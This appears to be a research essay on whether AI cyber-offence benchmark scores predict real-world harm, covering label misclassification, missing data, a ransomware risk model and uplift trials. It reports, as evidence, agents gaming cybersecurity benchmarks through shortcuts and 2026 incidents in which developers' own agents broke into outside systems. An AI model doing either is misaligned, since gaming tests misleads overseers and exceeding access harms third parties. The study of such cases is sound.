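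Exposure, meaning the number of AI-enabled attacks these firms faced, including failed ones, was even harder to estimate. Attackers don't announce their failures, and banks handle many of them privately. Mengesha and colleagues could estimate the number of possible targets, between 1,500 and 2,500 large financial firms worldwide, but that number could stay the same while the number of attacks doubled.

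To get around the missing AI labels, they assumed that AI use was "effectively ubiquitous" in sophisticated attacks on the financial sector. They based this partly on Verizon's analysis of Anthropic's data, in which the median of 793 actors had sought AI help with about 15 techniques. But Anthropic had found all 793 because they used Claude, so the analysis shows how attackers use AI but not what share of them use it. The assumption could still be true, since asking a chatbot for help is cheap and easy.

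If it is true, the label leaves no comparison group, which is also the problem with John Hultquist's suggestion to assume that every attacker uses AI. The number of AI-enabled breaches then equals the total number of breaches. Even with this simplification, the totals were too unreliable to show a trend. Mengesha and colleagues thought that attacks and AI use had both probably increased, but they rightly rated the trend unclassifiable. They suggest that government authorities may hold better data from firms' reports. Those reports could improve the count of breaches, but they would help less with identifying AI involvement unless regulators started asking about it.

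Defining AI involvement as any use can also hide the changes that matter most. Suppose attackers use AI in some way in 90% of intrusions, and agents run 2% of intrusions from start to finish. A much better model then comes out, and a year later the figures are 92% and 20%. A dataset that records only whether AI was used would show almost no change, so a benchmark that had correctly forecast the rise in agent-run intrusions would look wrong.

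Two analysts could also report 92% and 20% for the same intrusions if one counted any use of AI and the other counted only attacks run by an AI agent. A broad definition is still useful for deciding which incidents to collect, as long as each record describes what the model did.

### Correcting for missed and false cases

Even with a shared definition, the share of intrusions that investigators flag as AI-involved will usually differ from the true share. They will miss some cases and wrongly flag others. Two numbers describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of AI-involved intrusions that a method flags, and specificity is the share of other intrusions that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged share combines correct flags with false alarms:

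*flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)*

Rearranging this gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

*true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Suppose investigators examine 1,000 intrusions and flag 150 of them, or 15%, as AI-involved. If their method has a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.95, the true share is (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.25, or 40%. With 400 AI-involved intrusions and 600 others, the method would correctly flag 120 and wrongly flag 30, for a total of 150.

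The estimated true share depends heavily on specificity. At a specificity of 0.90, the same 150 flags imply a true share of 25%, and at 0.99, about 48%. At 0.85, false alarms alone would produce 150 flags, so the true share could be zero. The estimate depends just as much on sensitivity. With specificity back at 0.95, a sensitivity of 0.60 would imply a true share of about 18%, while a sensitivity of 0.15 would imply that every intrusion involved AI.

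IBM's 16% is close to this hypothetical 15%, and nobody has measured how often breached organisations correctly judge whether attackers used AI. The true share among the breaches it surveyed could therefore be well below or well above 16%.

Even if the denominators match, the reported share could rise from 16% to 25% without any change in the true share. Suppose the true share was 40% in both years and specificity stayed at 0.95. If organisations recognised 32.5% of AI-involved breaches in the first survey, the reported share would be 16%. If they recognised 55% in the second, it would be 25%. This much improvement is plausible because AI-enabled attacks received a lot of publicity between the two surveys. Organisations may also have become more willing to blame AI without good evidence, which would lower specificity and raise the reported share further.

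The correction also magnifies random error. If the 1,000 intrusions were a random sample, the flagged share of 15% would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Dividing by 0.25 quadruples that margin, so the corrected share of 40% could plausibly be from 31% to 49%. That range assumes the researchers know the sensitivity and specificity exactly.

Researchers could roughly estimate specificity from attacks that predate ChatGPT, as the Barracuda study did with old emails. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because the clearest AI cases, those with recovered transcripts, come disproportionately from careless attackers who used agents. A method that detects 60% of those cases might detect hardly any in which the attacker only asked a chatbot for advice, so assuming 60% sensitivity for all AI-enabled attacks would make the corrected share too low.

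## What missing labels do to a test of benchmark scores

Testing a benchmark requires comparing the harm from attacks that involve AI with the harm from other attacks, so even a good estimate of the share that involve AI would not be enough. Labels good enough for a rough estimate of that share can still be far too poor for this comparison.

### The test as an equation

Suppose a researcher groups models into generations, such as all those released in the same half-year. The test could then take this form:

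*uplift in harm = a + b × benchmark score + c × price + d × access + e × number of users + f × defences + error*

The researcher estimates a to f from the data. The important one is b, the extra uplift that comes with each additional benchmark point when the rest of the equation stays the same. If b is clearly above zero, the score has predictive validity.

The other terms account for changes in uplift unrelated to capability. Attackers may use a mediocre model heavily because it is cheap, or avoid a good one because its safeguards hinder them. The equation includes defences partly because defenders can use the same models. Bengio and colleagues point out that if a model can find software flaws quickly, a defender can use it to find and patch them before an attacker exploits them.

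Controlling for these things also changes what b means. A higher-scoring model may do more harm partly because it attracts more attackers, and holding the number of users fixed removes that part of the harm from b. The researcher would then be testing whether scores predict harm per user, but someone deciding whether to release a model presumably cares about total harm. It would be sensible to run the test both with and without holding the number of users fixed.

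Uplift is the hardest entry to fill in. A simple first attempt is to compare attacks that involved AI with attacks that did not:

*gap = share of AI-involved intrusions with severe outcomes − share of other intrusions with severe outcomes*

The examples below apply this to 1,000 intrusions, each with either a severe outcome, such as a week of lost services, or a mild one. All figures are hypothetical.

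### When most cases are unknown

For 100 of the 1,000 intrusions, investigators have determined whether the attacker used AI, and in 60 of those the attacker did. Nobody knows about the other 900. The overall share could therefore be anywhere from 6% (60 of 1,000), if none of them involved AI, to 96% (960 of 1,000), if all of them did.

The economist Charles Manski has spent decades developing this kind of calculation, which economists call partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives a general rule for missing data, which here becomes:

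*lowest possible share = known AI cases ÷ all cases*

*highest possible share = lowest possible share + unknown cases ÷ all cases*

The gap between the two bounds always equals the share of unknown cases, here 90 percentage points. A bigger dataset with the same share of unknown cases doesn't narrow it. With 10,000 intrusions, 1,000 of them settled and 600 of those involving AI, the bounds are still 6% and 96%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that this sort of problem is fundamentally different from the ordinary uncertainty of a small sample.

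Ignoring the unknown cases and reporting 60% is correct only if AI use is as common among the unknown cases as among the settled ones, as it would be if the answers were missing at random. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible for data that researchers collect by passive observation. It is especially doubtful here because investigators are more likely to look for AI when they have already seen some sign of it.

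Even bounds this wide show how much of a more precise figure comes from assumptions. Anyone who reports 60% from this evidence is claiming 600 AI-involved intrusions when only 60 have been confirmed. The obvious objection is that the bounds are too wide to use. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, later decided that the results were too large to be useful.

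Weaker assumptions can narrow the range without reducing it to a single number. If AI is no more common among the unknown cases than among the settled ones, which seems reasonable when investigators follow up signs of AI, the share lies between 6% and 60%. Manski also describes combining bounds from groups that should have the same true share. Suppose one incident response company's cases give bounds of 30% and 80%, and another's give 15% and 55%. If both companies' clients face the same mix of attackers, the share must lie between 30% and 55%. That assumption would be poor if one company worked for hospitals and the other for defence ministries.

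Knowing why an answer is missing can also help. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) obtained narrower bounds on how common HIV was in Malawi by distinguishing types of missing data. An incident form could separate cases that nobody examined from cases where the logs had already expired. Treating expired logs as missing at random might be reasonable if every victim deleted them on a fixed schedule, but not if careless victims lost them sooner.

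Missing labels make the gap even more uncertain than the share. Suppose the researcher knows the outcome of every intrusion, and 180 of the 1,000 were severe. Among the settled cases, 18 of the 60 that involved AI were severe (30%), compared with 4 of the other 40 (10%), so the gap is 20 points. That leaves 158 severe and 742 mild intrusions with no label. If all 158 severe ones involved AI and none of the mild ones did, the true gap would be about +80 points. If the reverse were true, it would be about −80. Without further assumptions, the researcher can't tell whether attacks that involve AI are more or less harmful than other attacks.

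### When some labels are wrong

Now suppose investigators have labelled all 1,000 intrusions but made mistakes. AI was involved in 400, and 30% of those had severe outcomes, compared with 10% of the other 600. The investigators recognise only 30% of the AI-involved intrusions (a sensitivity of 0.30) and correctly label 95% of the others (a specificity of 0.95).

| Investigators' label | Really involved AI | Really did not | Severe outcomes | Share severe |
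|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 120 | 30 | 36 + 3 = 39 | 26% |
| No AI | 280 | 570 | 84 + 57 = 141 | 16.6% |

The true gap is 20 points, but the researcher sees a gap of about 9. Each group contains some cases that belong in the other, so the two look more alike than they are:

*observed gap = true gap × (AI share of cases labelled "AI" − AI share of cases labelled "no AI")*

Here that is 20 × (0.80 − 0.33), or 9.4 points. Missed cases distort the result more than false alarms do, because a third of the "no AI" group used AI.

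Medical researchers face the same problem when vaccination records are incomplete. *Exposure misclassification bias in the estimation of vaccine effectiveness* shows that the size of the error depends on the true share of people vaccinated, the sensitivity and specificity of the records, and the risk of disease with and without the vaccine. Each of these has an equivalent in the example above. According to *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification*, sensitivity matters most when vaccination is common, and specificity when it is rare.

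Labeling errors shrink the observed gap most when AI use is very common or very rare. If attackers used AI in 80% of intrusions, three-quarters of the "no AI" group would have involved AI, and the observed gap would be about 4 points. If they used it in only 5%, three-quarters of the "AI" group would not have involved AI, and the gap would again be about 4 points. This could mislead someone comparing model generations, because as AI use grew from 5% to 40% of intrusions, the observed gap would rise from 4 points to 9 even if the true gap stayed at 20. Benchmark scores would probably have risen over the same period, so they would appear to have predicted a widening gap even though the true gap had not changed.

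A researcher who knows the sensitivity and specificity can correct the gap, but the correction magnifies random error, as it does for the share. With a random sample of 1,000 intrusions, correcting the gap from 9.4 points to 20 would increase its margin of error from about 7.5 points to about 16.

All of this assumes that investigators' mistakes don't depend on how severe the attack was. Epidemiologists call such mistakes non-differential misclassification. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* says they usually make an effect look smaller.

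Some of those exceptions are likely in cyber data. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* mentions studies in which people report both the exposure and the outcome on the same questionnaire, so errors in one can be linked to errors in the other. IBM's breach survey could have this problem, since a respondent who dramatises a breach might both overstate the cost and blame AI.

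According to the paper, errors among several categories of exposure can also push a result in either direction. The "which model" entry in an incident record would have this problem. Suppose attackers use models A, B and C in 100 intrusions each, with severe outcomes in 10%, 20% and 30%. If investigators wrongly attribute half of C's cases to B, the share of severe outcomes for B rises from 20% to 23%, and B looks more dangerous relative to A than it is.

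Misclassification can also exaggerate an effect when researchers compare whole periods instead of individual attacks. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* (Webster, 2007) demonstrates this with groups of people whose exposure to a hazard differs. Suppose the true share of intrusions using AI grows from 20% to 40%, and the overall share with severe outcomes rises from 14% to 18% as a result. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, the recorded share of AI use grows only from 10% to 15%. Dividing the 4-point rise in severe outcomes by the 5-point rise in recorded AI use, the researcher infers that the rate of severe outcomes is 80 points higher in intrusions that use AI than in those that don't. The true gap is 20 points, and the same errors would shrink it by more than half in a comparison within one period.

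### When detection improves

Detection rates can also change between periods, as they may have done between IBM's two surveys. Suppose attackers use AI in 400 of 1,000 intrusions in each of two years, but investigators recognise 10% of those cases in the first year and 30% in the second. Recorded cases would triple, from 40 to 120, although attackers' use of AI had not changed. If the best model's benchmark score rose from 40% to 60% over the same period, higher scores would appear to predict more AI-enabled attacks.

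A method that misses the same proportion of cases every year is much less of a problem. Mengesha and colleagues explain that stable biases tend to cancel out in comparisons between two periods measured in the same way. They cite research suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. If that proportion stayed the same, complaints would still double whenever fraud doubled.

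Detection of AI use probably won't stay that stable, and it could get worse or better. If the share of AI-assisted incidents identified as such fell from 30% to 10% while the number of these incidents doubled, recorded cases would fall by a third, and a benchmark that had correctly forecast more harm would look wrong.

Measuring the average harm per recorded case instead of counting cases doesn't avoid the problem. Perhaps the 40 cases recorded in the first year were the most conspicuous ones, and half of them were severe. Better detection then adds 80 quieter cases in the second year, 20% of them severe. The share of severe cases falls from 50% to 30% while the count triples, so the same benchmark looks right by one measure and wrong by the other.

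As with Anthropic's two half-years of banned accounts, the fairest comparison would apply the newer method to both years' cases, if the evidence still exists.

### When investigators choose which cases to examine

Victims with large losses have more reason to pay for a thorough investigation, so investigators may find AI mainly in severe attacks simply because that is where they look for it. A similar problem in medicine, called verification bias, arises when doctors give the definitive test mostly to patients who already seem ill.

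Suppose AI makes no difference to severity. Attackers use it in 400 of 1,000 intrusions, and 20% of intrusions are severe whether or not AI is used. Investigators examine 80% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones, and always correctly determine whether AI was used. They confirm AI use in 64 severe and 32 mild intrusions, so two-thirds of the confirmed AI cases are severe. If the dataset labels the remaining 904 cases "no AI", only 15% of those are severe. The 52-point gap comes entirely from the choice of which cases to examine.

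In this example, recording the unexamined cases separately solves the problem. The investigators also examined 96 severe and 48 mild intrusions that did not involve AI. Two-thirds of those are severe too, so a comparison restricted to examined cases correctly shows no gap.

That solution fails if AI use makes an investigation more likely, as when somebody finds a careless attacker's chat logs. Suppose such finds lead investigators to examine 40% of the mild AI-involved intrusions but still only 10% of the other mild ones. The examined AI cases now consist of 64 severe and 128 mild intrusions, so a third are severe, compared with two-thirds of the examined cases without AI. AI now appears to make attacks much less harmful, although in this example it still has no effect on harm.

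Victims' accounts can also be selective. *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings*, which concerns studies of pesticides and health, notes that people with a disease may be more likely to recall an earlier exposure, which makes the link look stronger than it is. Similarly, someone whose company nearly went bankrupt because of a fraudulent email may think harder about whether it read as if a chatbot had written it.

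Some datasets contain few mild cases. In Verizon's data on large financial firms, about 87% of the recorded incidents in one year and 96% in the next were confirmed breaches. Mengesha and colleagues think this is probably because firms tend to deal with other incidents internally instead of reporting them. A researcher using these data would struggle to compare AI's role in mild and severe incidents, even with perfect labels for every case.

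### Sampling the unknown cases

Researchers could avoid much of this by thoroughly investigating a random sample of the unknown cases. Manski regards an ideal randomised experiment as perhaps the only setting in which scientists agree that data are missing at random. Random sampling has a similar advantage, because neither the victim's losses nor the attacker's carelessness affects which cases the researchers examine.

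In the first example, investigators had found AI in 60 of 100 settled cases, and 900 were unknown. Suppose researchers draw 100 of the 900 at random and establish that 45 involved AI. Their estimate for all 1,000 is:

*overall share = (60 + 900 × 0.45) ÷ 1,000 = 46.5%*

The sample's margin of error is nearly 10 points, but it applies only to the 900 unknown cases, so the margin for the overall share is about 9 points. The sample narrows the plausible range from 6–96% to roughly 38–55%. If investigators had instead picked 100 cases because they looked interesting, the range would have narrowed by only 10 points.

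This works only if the researchers can settle every case they draw. If they settle 80 of the 100 and find AI in 36, anywhere from none to all of the other 20 could have involved AI. The overall share is then between 38% and 56%, before allowing for sampling error. That range is much narrower than the original bounds, but a larger sample with the same proportion of unsettled cases would not reduce it, because it comes from missing evidence.

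Researchers should therefore draw the sample soon after victims report their incidents, and ask those victims to preserve their logs before the search for AI involvement begins. They would also need AI companies to search their own records for the sampled cases. Some victims would refuse to take part, and replacing them with more willing ones would bring back the selection bias that random sampling was meant to avoid. A regulator that could require cooperation would probably get better results than a university.

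The same sample can measure how well routine investigations detect AI involvement. If the investigators' usual method flags 14 of the 45 AI-involved cases, its sensitivity is about 31%, give or take roughly 14 points. Repeating the measurement every year would show whether detection had improved.

A hundred cases are enough to roughly estimate the share of incidents that involved AI, but not the gap in severe outcomes between incidents with and without it. If about 30% of 45 AI cases and 10% of 55 other cases were severe, the 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about 16 points. Drawing 50 severe and 50 mild cases, then weighting them to match the full set, would reduce the margin to roughly 13 points. Halving the original margin to 8 points would take about 400 cases. A benchmark test needs an estimate of the gap for each generation of models, so five generations would require about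 2,000 thorough investigations. That seems unrealistic unless most cases take little work to settle.

### What perfect labels would leave open

Even if researchers knew which of the 1,000 intrusions involved AI, the 20-point gap might not be uplift. Suppose that, with or without AI, skilled crews cause severe damage in 40% of their attacks and unskilled attackers never do. If skilled crews carried out 300 of the 400 attacks with AI and 150 of the 600 without it, severe damage would occur in 30% of the attacks with AI and 10% of those without it, a 20-point gap even though AI provided no uplift.

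Manski treats the unobserved outcome, here what would have happened without AI, as another kind of missing data. Of the 400 intrusions that involved AI, 120 had severe outcomes. AI's effect could range from adding 120 severe outcomes, if none of the 400 would have been severe without it, to preventing 280, if all of them would have been. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that such worst-case bounds often include zero, which makes them uninteresting in practice.

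Some of that range is far-fetched. If we assume that a model never makes an attack less harmful, the range narrows to between 0 and 120 added severe outcomes. That assumption could be wrong, since a model's noisy mistakes might get its user caught. The simple comparison relies on the much stronger assumption that, without AI, the 400 attacks would have had the same 10% severe rate as those by attackers who didn't use it. Under that assumption, 40 of the attacks would have been severe anyway, and the other 80 severe outcomes are attributed to AI.

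Comparing the severity of attacks made with and without AI can also miss uplift. Suppose 10% of attacks are severe in both groups, and attackers with a model carry out 400 intrusions when they would have managed only 200 without it. AI has doubled the number of severe attacks they carry out, from 20 to 40, but the comparison shows no difference. Detecting that increase would require records of how many attacks the same people carried out before they had the model.

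Comparing generations of models is also difficult because there are so few of them. The equation has six numbers to estimate, a to f, so with six generations a researcher can normally find values that fit the data perfectly, whether or not the benchmark measures anything relevant. Webster makes the same point about comparisons of two groups, which can't adjust for other factors.

Data from more model generations would be of limited help, because many other things change along with benchmark scores. Bengio and colleagues report that AI performance on cyber benchmarks has improved in several areas. The number of people using AI has also grown, and the rules on reporting incidents have changed. If harm also rises, it will correlate with scores, but also with anything else that has risen. Separating these explanations would require generations in which scores and the other trends moved in different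 directions.

Comparing only a few periods also exaggerates the effect of small background trends. Suppose AI use grows from 20% to 40% of intrusions, intrusions involving AI are 20 percentage points more likely to be severe than others, and all intrusions become 2 points more likely to be severe for an unrelated reason. A researcher who pools the individual cases without regard to date would estimate the gap at about 20.5 points. A researcher who compares only the two periods' totals would see severe outcomes rise from 14% to 20%, which implies a gap of 30 points. The second estimate's error is 21 times as large as the first's. In Webster's example, it is 25 times as large.

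Researchers would do better to compare models that came out at about the same time but have different scores, since general trends in crime and reporting would affect them all. The models would still differ in price, safeguards and how closely their providers monitor them. If a company released a model to some customers before others, researchers could compare how the harm caused by attackers changed among those with access and those without. This comparison assumes that harm would otherwise have changed in the same way for both groups, an assumption Manski calls questionable. It would be particularly doubtful here, because attackers who lack access can steal somebody else's account.

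## What is used in place of outcome data

Analysts can't yet run the direct test, so they estimate the steps between a benchmark score and harm. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that a capability score can't replace those estimates, because it doesn't measure how often attackers will use the capability or how much damage they will do with it. To judge the damage, they ask who is likely to adopt the model, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it enables attacks by people who couldn't carry them out before. AI-written phishing emails add little on the last two points, because people could already write such emails and a newcomer would still need the rest of a phishing operation.

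A benchmark may also reward something attackers don't want. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, testing how convincing a model's emails are would be a poor way to measure the model's value to those scammers.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make an AI system misclassify them, as a precedent for extensive research on an attack without documented harm. Researchers studied adversarial examples for a decade, and the 2013 paper that started much of this work has more than 18,000 citations. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using the mathematical version of the attack to cause harm in a working system. Criminals who wanted to fool a camera typically did something simpler, such as wearing a mask.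 The lack of documented cases is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a company whose classifier failed might never learn why.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks of all kinds in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 of them (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those included a principled justification for their severity thresholds. A hacking benchmark that counts solved tasks has the same weakness if it gives equal credit for breaking into a hobbyist's web page and taking over a hospital's server.

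Yu and colleagues recommend combining a benchmark's failure rate with an estimate of how often the tested situation occurs in real life. Suppose two chatbots each answer 5% of harmful requests, but one receives 100 such requests a day and the other 1,000. They have the same score, but the second gives ten times as many harmful answers. A chatbot company can estimate the number of requests from its own logs. For a hacking benchmark, investigators would need to know how often attackers use a model for the tested task, and they seldom do.

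### A risk model for ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to estimate harm from benchmark scores. It presents nine risk models, covering attacks from amateur phishing to state espionage. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller companies.

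The attacker in this model is a group of about ten people with roughly $1 million, using ransomware supplied by a larger gang. The victim has 75 to 250 employees. The group breaks in through a flaw in a public-facing web application or device, often one the victim should already have patched. It steals data before encrypting it, so it can threaten to publish the data as well as withhold the key.

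Murray and colleagues first estimated the yearly harm without AI:

*harm per year = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × harm per successful attack*

*10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million = about $102 million*

Few of these numbers are direct observations. The researchers estimated the ten groups by starting with 700 ransomware affiliates, a figure they extrapolated from the known size of one gang. They assumed that about 200 of these were groups of the right kind, that 40% of those attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten.

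The figure of 200 attempts is a compromise between three estimates: 150 from the group's working hours, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the assumption that a gang needs about one paid ransom a month to stay motivated. The 350 estimate divides past successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%. Using the researchers' own final rate of 6.4% would have given about 550, above the 500 they treat as the top of the plausible range.

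They calculated the chance of success by multiplying the chances of nine steps, each of which has to work:

*0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 6.4%*

The steps, in order, are getting in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights, exploring the network, moving to other machines, collecting data, staying in contact with the malware, sending the data out and encrypting the files. Treating each step as either a success or a failure keeps the calculation manageable, but a real attacker might steal half the data and still collect a ransom.

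The last factor, harm per successful attack, combines $650,000 in recovery costs with an average ransom of $165,000. The average is that low because the researchers assumed that only 30% of victims pay.

### Where the benchmarks and experts come in

Murray and colleagues then asked how AI would change these factors. They used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which consists of 40 real vulnerabilities from companies' bug bounty programmes. They ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and described an AI system by the hardest task it could solve. An expert might have to estimate, for example, how likely attackers would be to get in if they had an AI that could solve a particular BountyBench task.

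BountyBench informs the estimates for getting in, running code and gaining administrator rights, as well as the number of groups and attempts. Cybench informs most of the rest, though some of these connections are weak. For example, the researchers link it to ransom payments because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well a model could encrypt a victim's files. They concede that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

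Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty, with a best guess, a plausible range and a statement of confidence for each. The experts then discussed their answers and gave a second set. Murray and colleagues relied on the experts' judgement because "no objectively verifiable data" connects benchmark scores to uplift in these factors. In the equation for testing a benchmark, the experts supplied the number *b*, which researchers would otherwise have estimated from incidents.

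The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of groups, and more so as the benchmark tasks got harder. One gave an estimate a third the size of the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every task, which implies that the benchmark score doesn't affect the factor being estimated.

The researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five fictional experts. They used only these simulated experts for the other eight risk models. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the human experts' answers aren't known to be right, close agreement with them shows only that the language model can imitate their guesses.

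Finally, a computer drew values from the experts' ranges, multiplied them and repeated this many times. With the simulated experts' estimates for the AI of late 2025, the middle 90% of results ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, a factor of about 200. The human experts' estimates implied much larger increases in harm, sometimes more than ten times those implied by the simulated experts. Subtracting the $102 million baseline from any of these results would not give the uplift, because the baseline was calculated by multiplying single best guesses, while the simulation produces a skewed range of values.

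Even this range leaves out some of the uncertainty. The model assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond with new defences. In two of the nine risk models, current AI appeared to reduce harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' predictions that AI tools would hinder attackers. But they also found that the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average regardless of AI's effect, so at least part of the apparent reduction comes from the method.

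The benchmarks have also become outdated quickly. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported a score of nearly 100% on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6, so the half of the risk model that relies on Cybench is already at its upper setting and can't register further improvement. The paper adds that models inflate their cybersecurity scores by taking shortcuts.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and hope experts will instead use the numbers to find out where they disagree. This seems reasonable, because someone who thinks a gang makes 500 attempts a year can change the model's figure of 200 and see how the result changes. They couldn't do that with a benchmark score and a warning that the risk is "high". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also uses Bayesian networks, the kind of linked-probability diagram behind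 the ransomware model, to help decide how much risk is too much.

### What attributed incidents could check

Incident records could replace some of these guesses. The table gives the no-AI estimates for six parts of the ransomware model, with the range Murray and colleagues thought plausible.

| Part of the model | Estimate without AI | Records that could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 (1–40) | Cases in which investigators identified both the group and its use of AI |
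| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | Attackers' own files, since victims seldom report failed attacks |
| Getting in | 60% (25–90%) | Transcripts that include failures, matched to victims' logs |
| Moving to other machines | 65% (50–80%) | The same group's results before and after it adopted a model |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 ($300,000–$1.5 million) | Victims' accounts or insurance claims |
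| Average ransom | $165,000 ($50,000–$400,000) | Negotiation records and payments on the blockchain |

The costs would be the easiest to check, but they depend least on what the benchmarks test. The chances of success matter more, and checking them requires records of failed attempts, which a collection of successful break-ins lacks. Files from an attacker's server, like those CloudSEK found, are more useful because they can include attempts that failed.

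A check would also need many attempts. The simulated experts' best estimate was that the AI of late 2025 would raise the chance of getting in from 60% to about 66%. Researchers would need roughly 1,000 attempts with AI and 1,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Showing that the forecast was wrong might be harder still, because its plausible range for this step ran from 18% to 93%, and almost any result would be compatible with that.

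To check the role of the benchmarks in the model, researchers would need to know which AI version was used in each case. They could then see whether attackers got in more often with versions that solved harder BountyBench tasks. A search of research preprints and the wider web found no 2026 study that directly compares benchmark scores with observed misuse. The closest dataset is probably the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed, but the published results aren't broken down by AI version and don't show what victims lost.

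### Incidents caused by developers' own agents

In 2026, AI companies' own agents attacked real systems in several incidents. Much of the ideal incident record is available for these cases, because the developer knows which model it was running and has that model's test scores and the logs, and the victim can supply at least part of the outcome.

Real incidents are useful because of what *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* calls the "eval-to-real gap". Real attacks involve different tools, more complex systems and defenders who respond, so a model that does well in evaluations might still get stuck on a real company's network. An agent that breaks into a real company shows that the ability carried over for at least one model.

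Epoch AI's *openai accidentally hacked hugging face* argues that, given earlier benchmark results, an attack of this kind by a model with its safeguards disabled should not have been a surprise, even though nobody could have predicted the exact details. Several independent tests had already suggested that leading models could find flaws in real software and write working exploits for them.

This is decent evidence that the benchmarks measure a real ability. However, the relevant warnings are easier to find once the incident has happened, and a single break-in by a high-scoring model doesn't show that a lower-scoring one would have failed. Developers could provide a better test by publishing how often no break-in occurred. Suppose a company ran 10,000 sessions with each of two models, under the same safeguards and with the same internet access. If the higher-scoring model broke into outside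 systems in 12 sessions and the other in one, that would begin to show whether the score predicts real break-ins. Developers would still need to separate ability from inclination, since a very capable model might stay within its instructions.

Outsiders also depend on the companies' accounts. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a July 2026 review, notes that the organisations involved wrote the reports it used while still investigating. It describes benchmark scores as proxies for certain offensive behaviours, "not estimates of deployment risk", partly because results depend heavily on the set-up. In one set of injection-attack measurements, results ranged from 24% to 98% depending on the agent, the task and the defences.

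These incidents provide very little evidence about uplift to criminals, because there was no attacker for the model to help. All of the harm was due to AI, since there would have been no attack without the agent, but we can't infer from this what a ransomware gang would gain from the same model. The gang would have to pay for the computing power and get around the model's safeguards, and it would choose victims who could pay. It might already have people who can do the same work.

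If researchers ever find a weak correlation between scores and harm, the incidents can help them interpret it. The incidents make it less likely that the benchmark measured an ability that exists only in exercises, and more likely that attackers had no use for the ability or that something else held them back.

### The case for acting without outcome data

The best reason not to wait for outcome data is that collecting it requires people to be harmed. Suppose that restricting access to a new model for three months would cost its developer $20 million. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that an unrestricted release would cause an extra $500 million of harm, all of which the restriction would prevent. The expected harm is $50 million, so the restriction is worthwhile even though the harm would probably never happen. If the developer waited for labelled incidents, it would be choosing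 to let the harm occur in order to measure it. If the model were open-weight, the developer also couldn't reverse the release, because nobody can recall the copies.

Successful precautions also prevent the incidents that would show they were needed. If a high score leads a company to restrict a model and attackers never get to use it, the score will look like a false alarm. Requiring incidents to confirm a benchmark before anyone acts on it would therefore favour benchmarks that people had ignored.

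Without outcome data, researchers can still make tests more like real attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack and a simulated industrial control system that takes seven. The institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose as the models received more computing power during the attack, with no sign of levelling off. A test that allows little computing power may therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

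*AgentCyberRange* (2026) tests models on real web applications and on company-like networks with some defences. The models could break into the applications and make progress inside the networks, but they were "not yet reliable autonomous attackers". A model may have read about a public vulnerability during training, so *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) uses five private software environments, including some flaws that were still unpatched. Models scored better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them in two environments and worse in three. After a defender stopped the first exploit, a different one succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, so passing a single security test doesn't prove that a repair is complete.

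Controlled trials with people come closer to measuring uplift, because they can compare participants who have AI with participants who don't. The research organisation RAND published such a trial in May 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues). A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that RAND's earlier uplift study had found no statistically significant benefit. Participants struggled even with AI and almost never solved the harder challenges. But Sperisen and colleagues concluded that the agents of April 2026 made offensive capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had.

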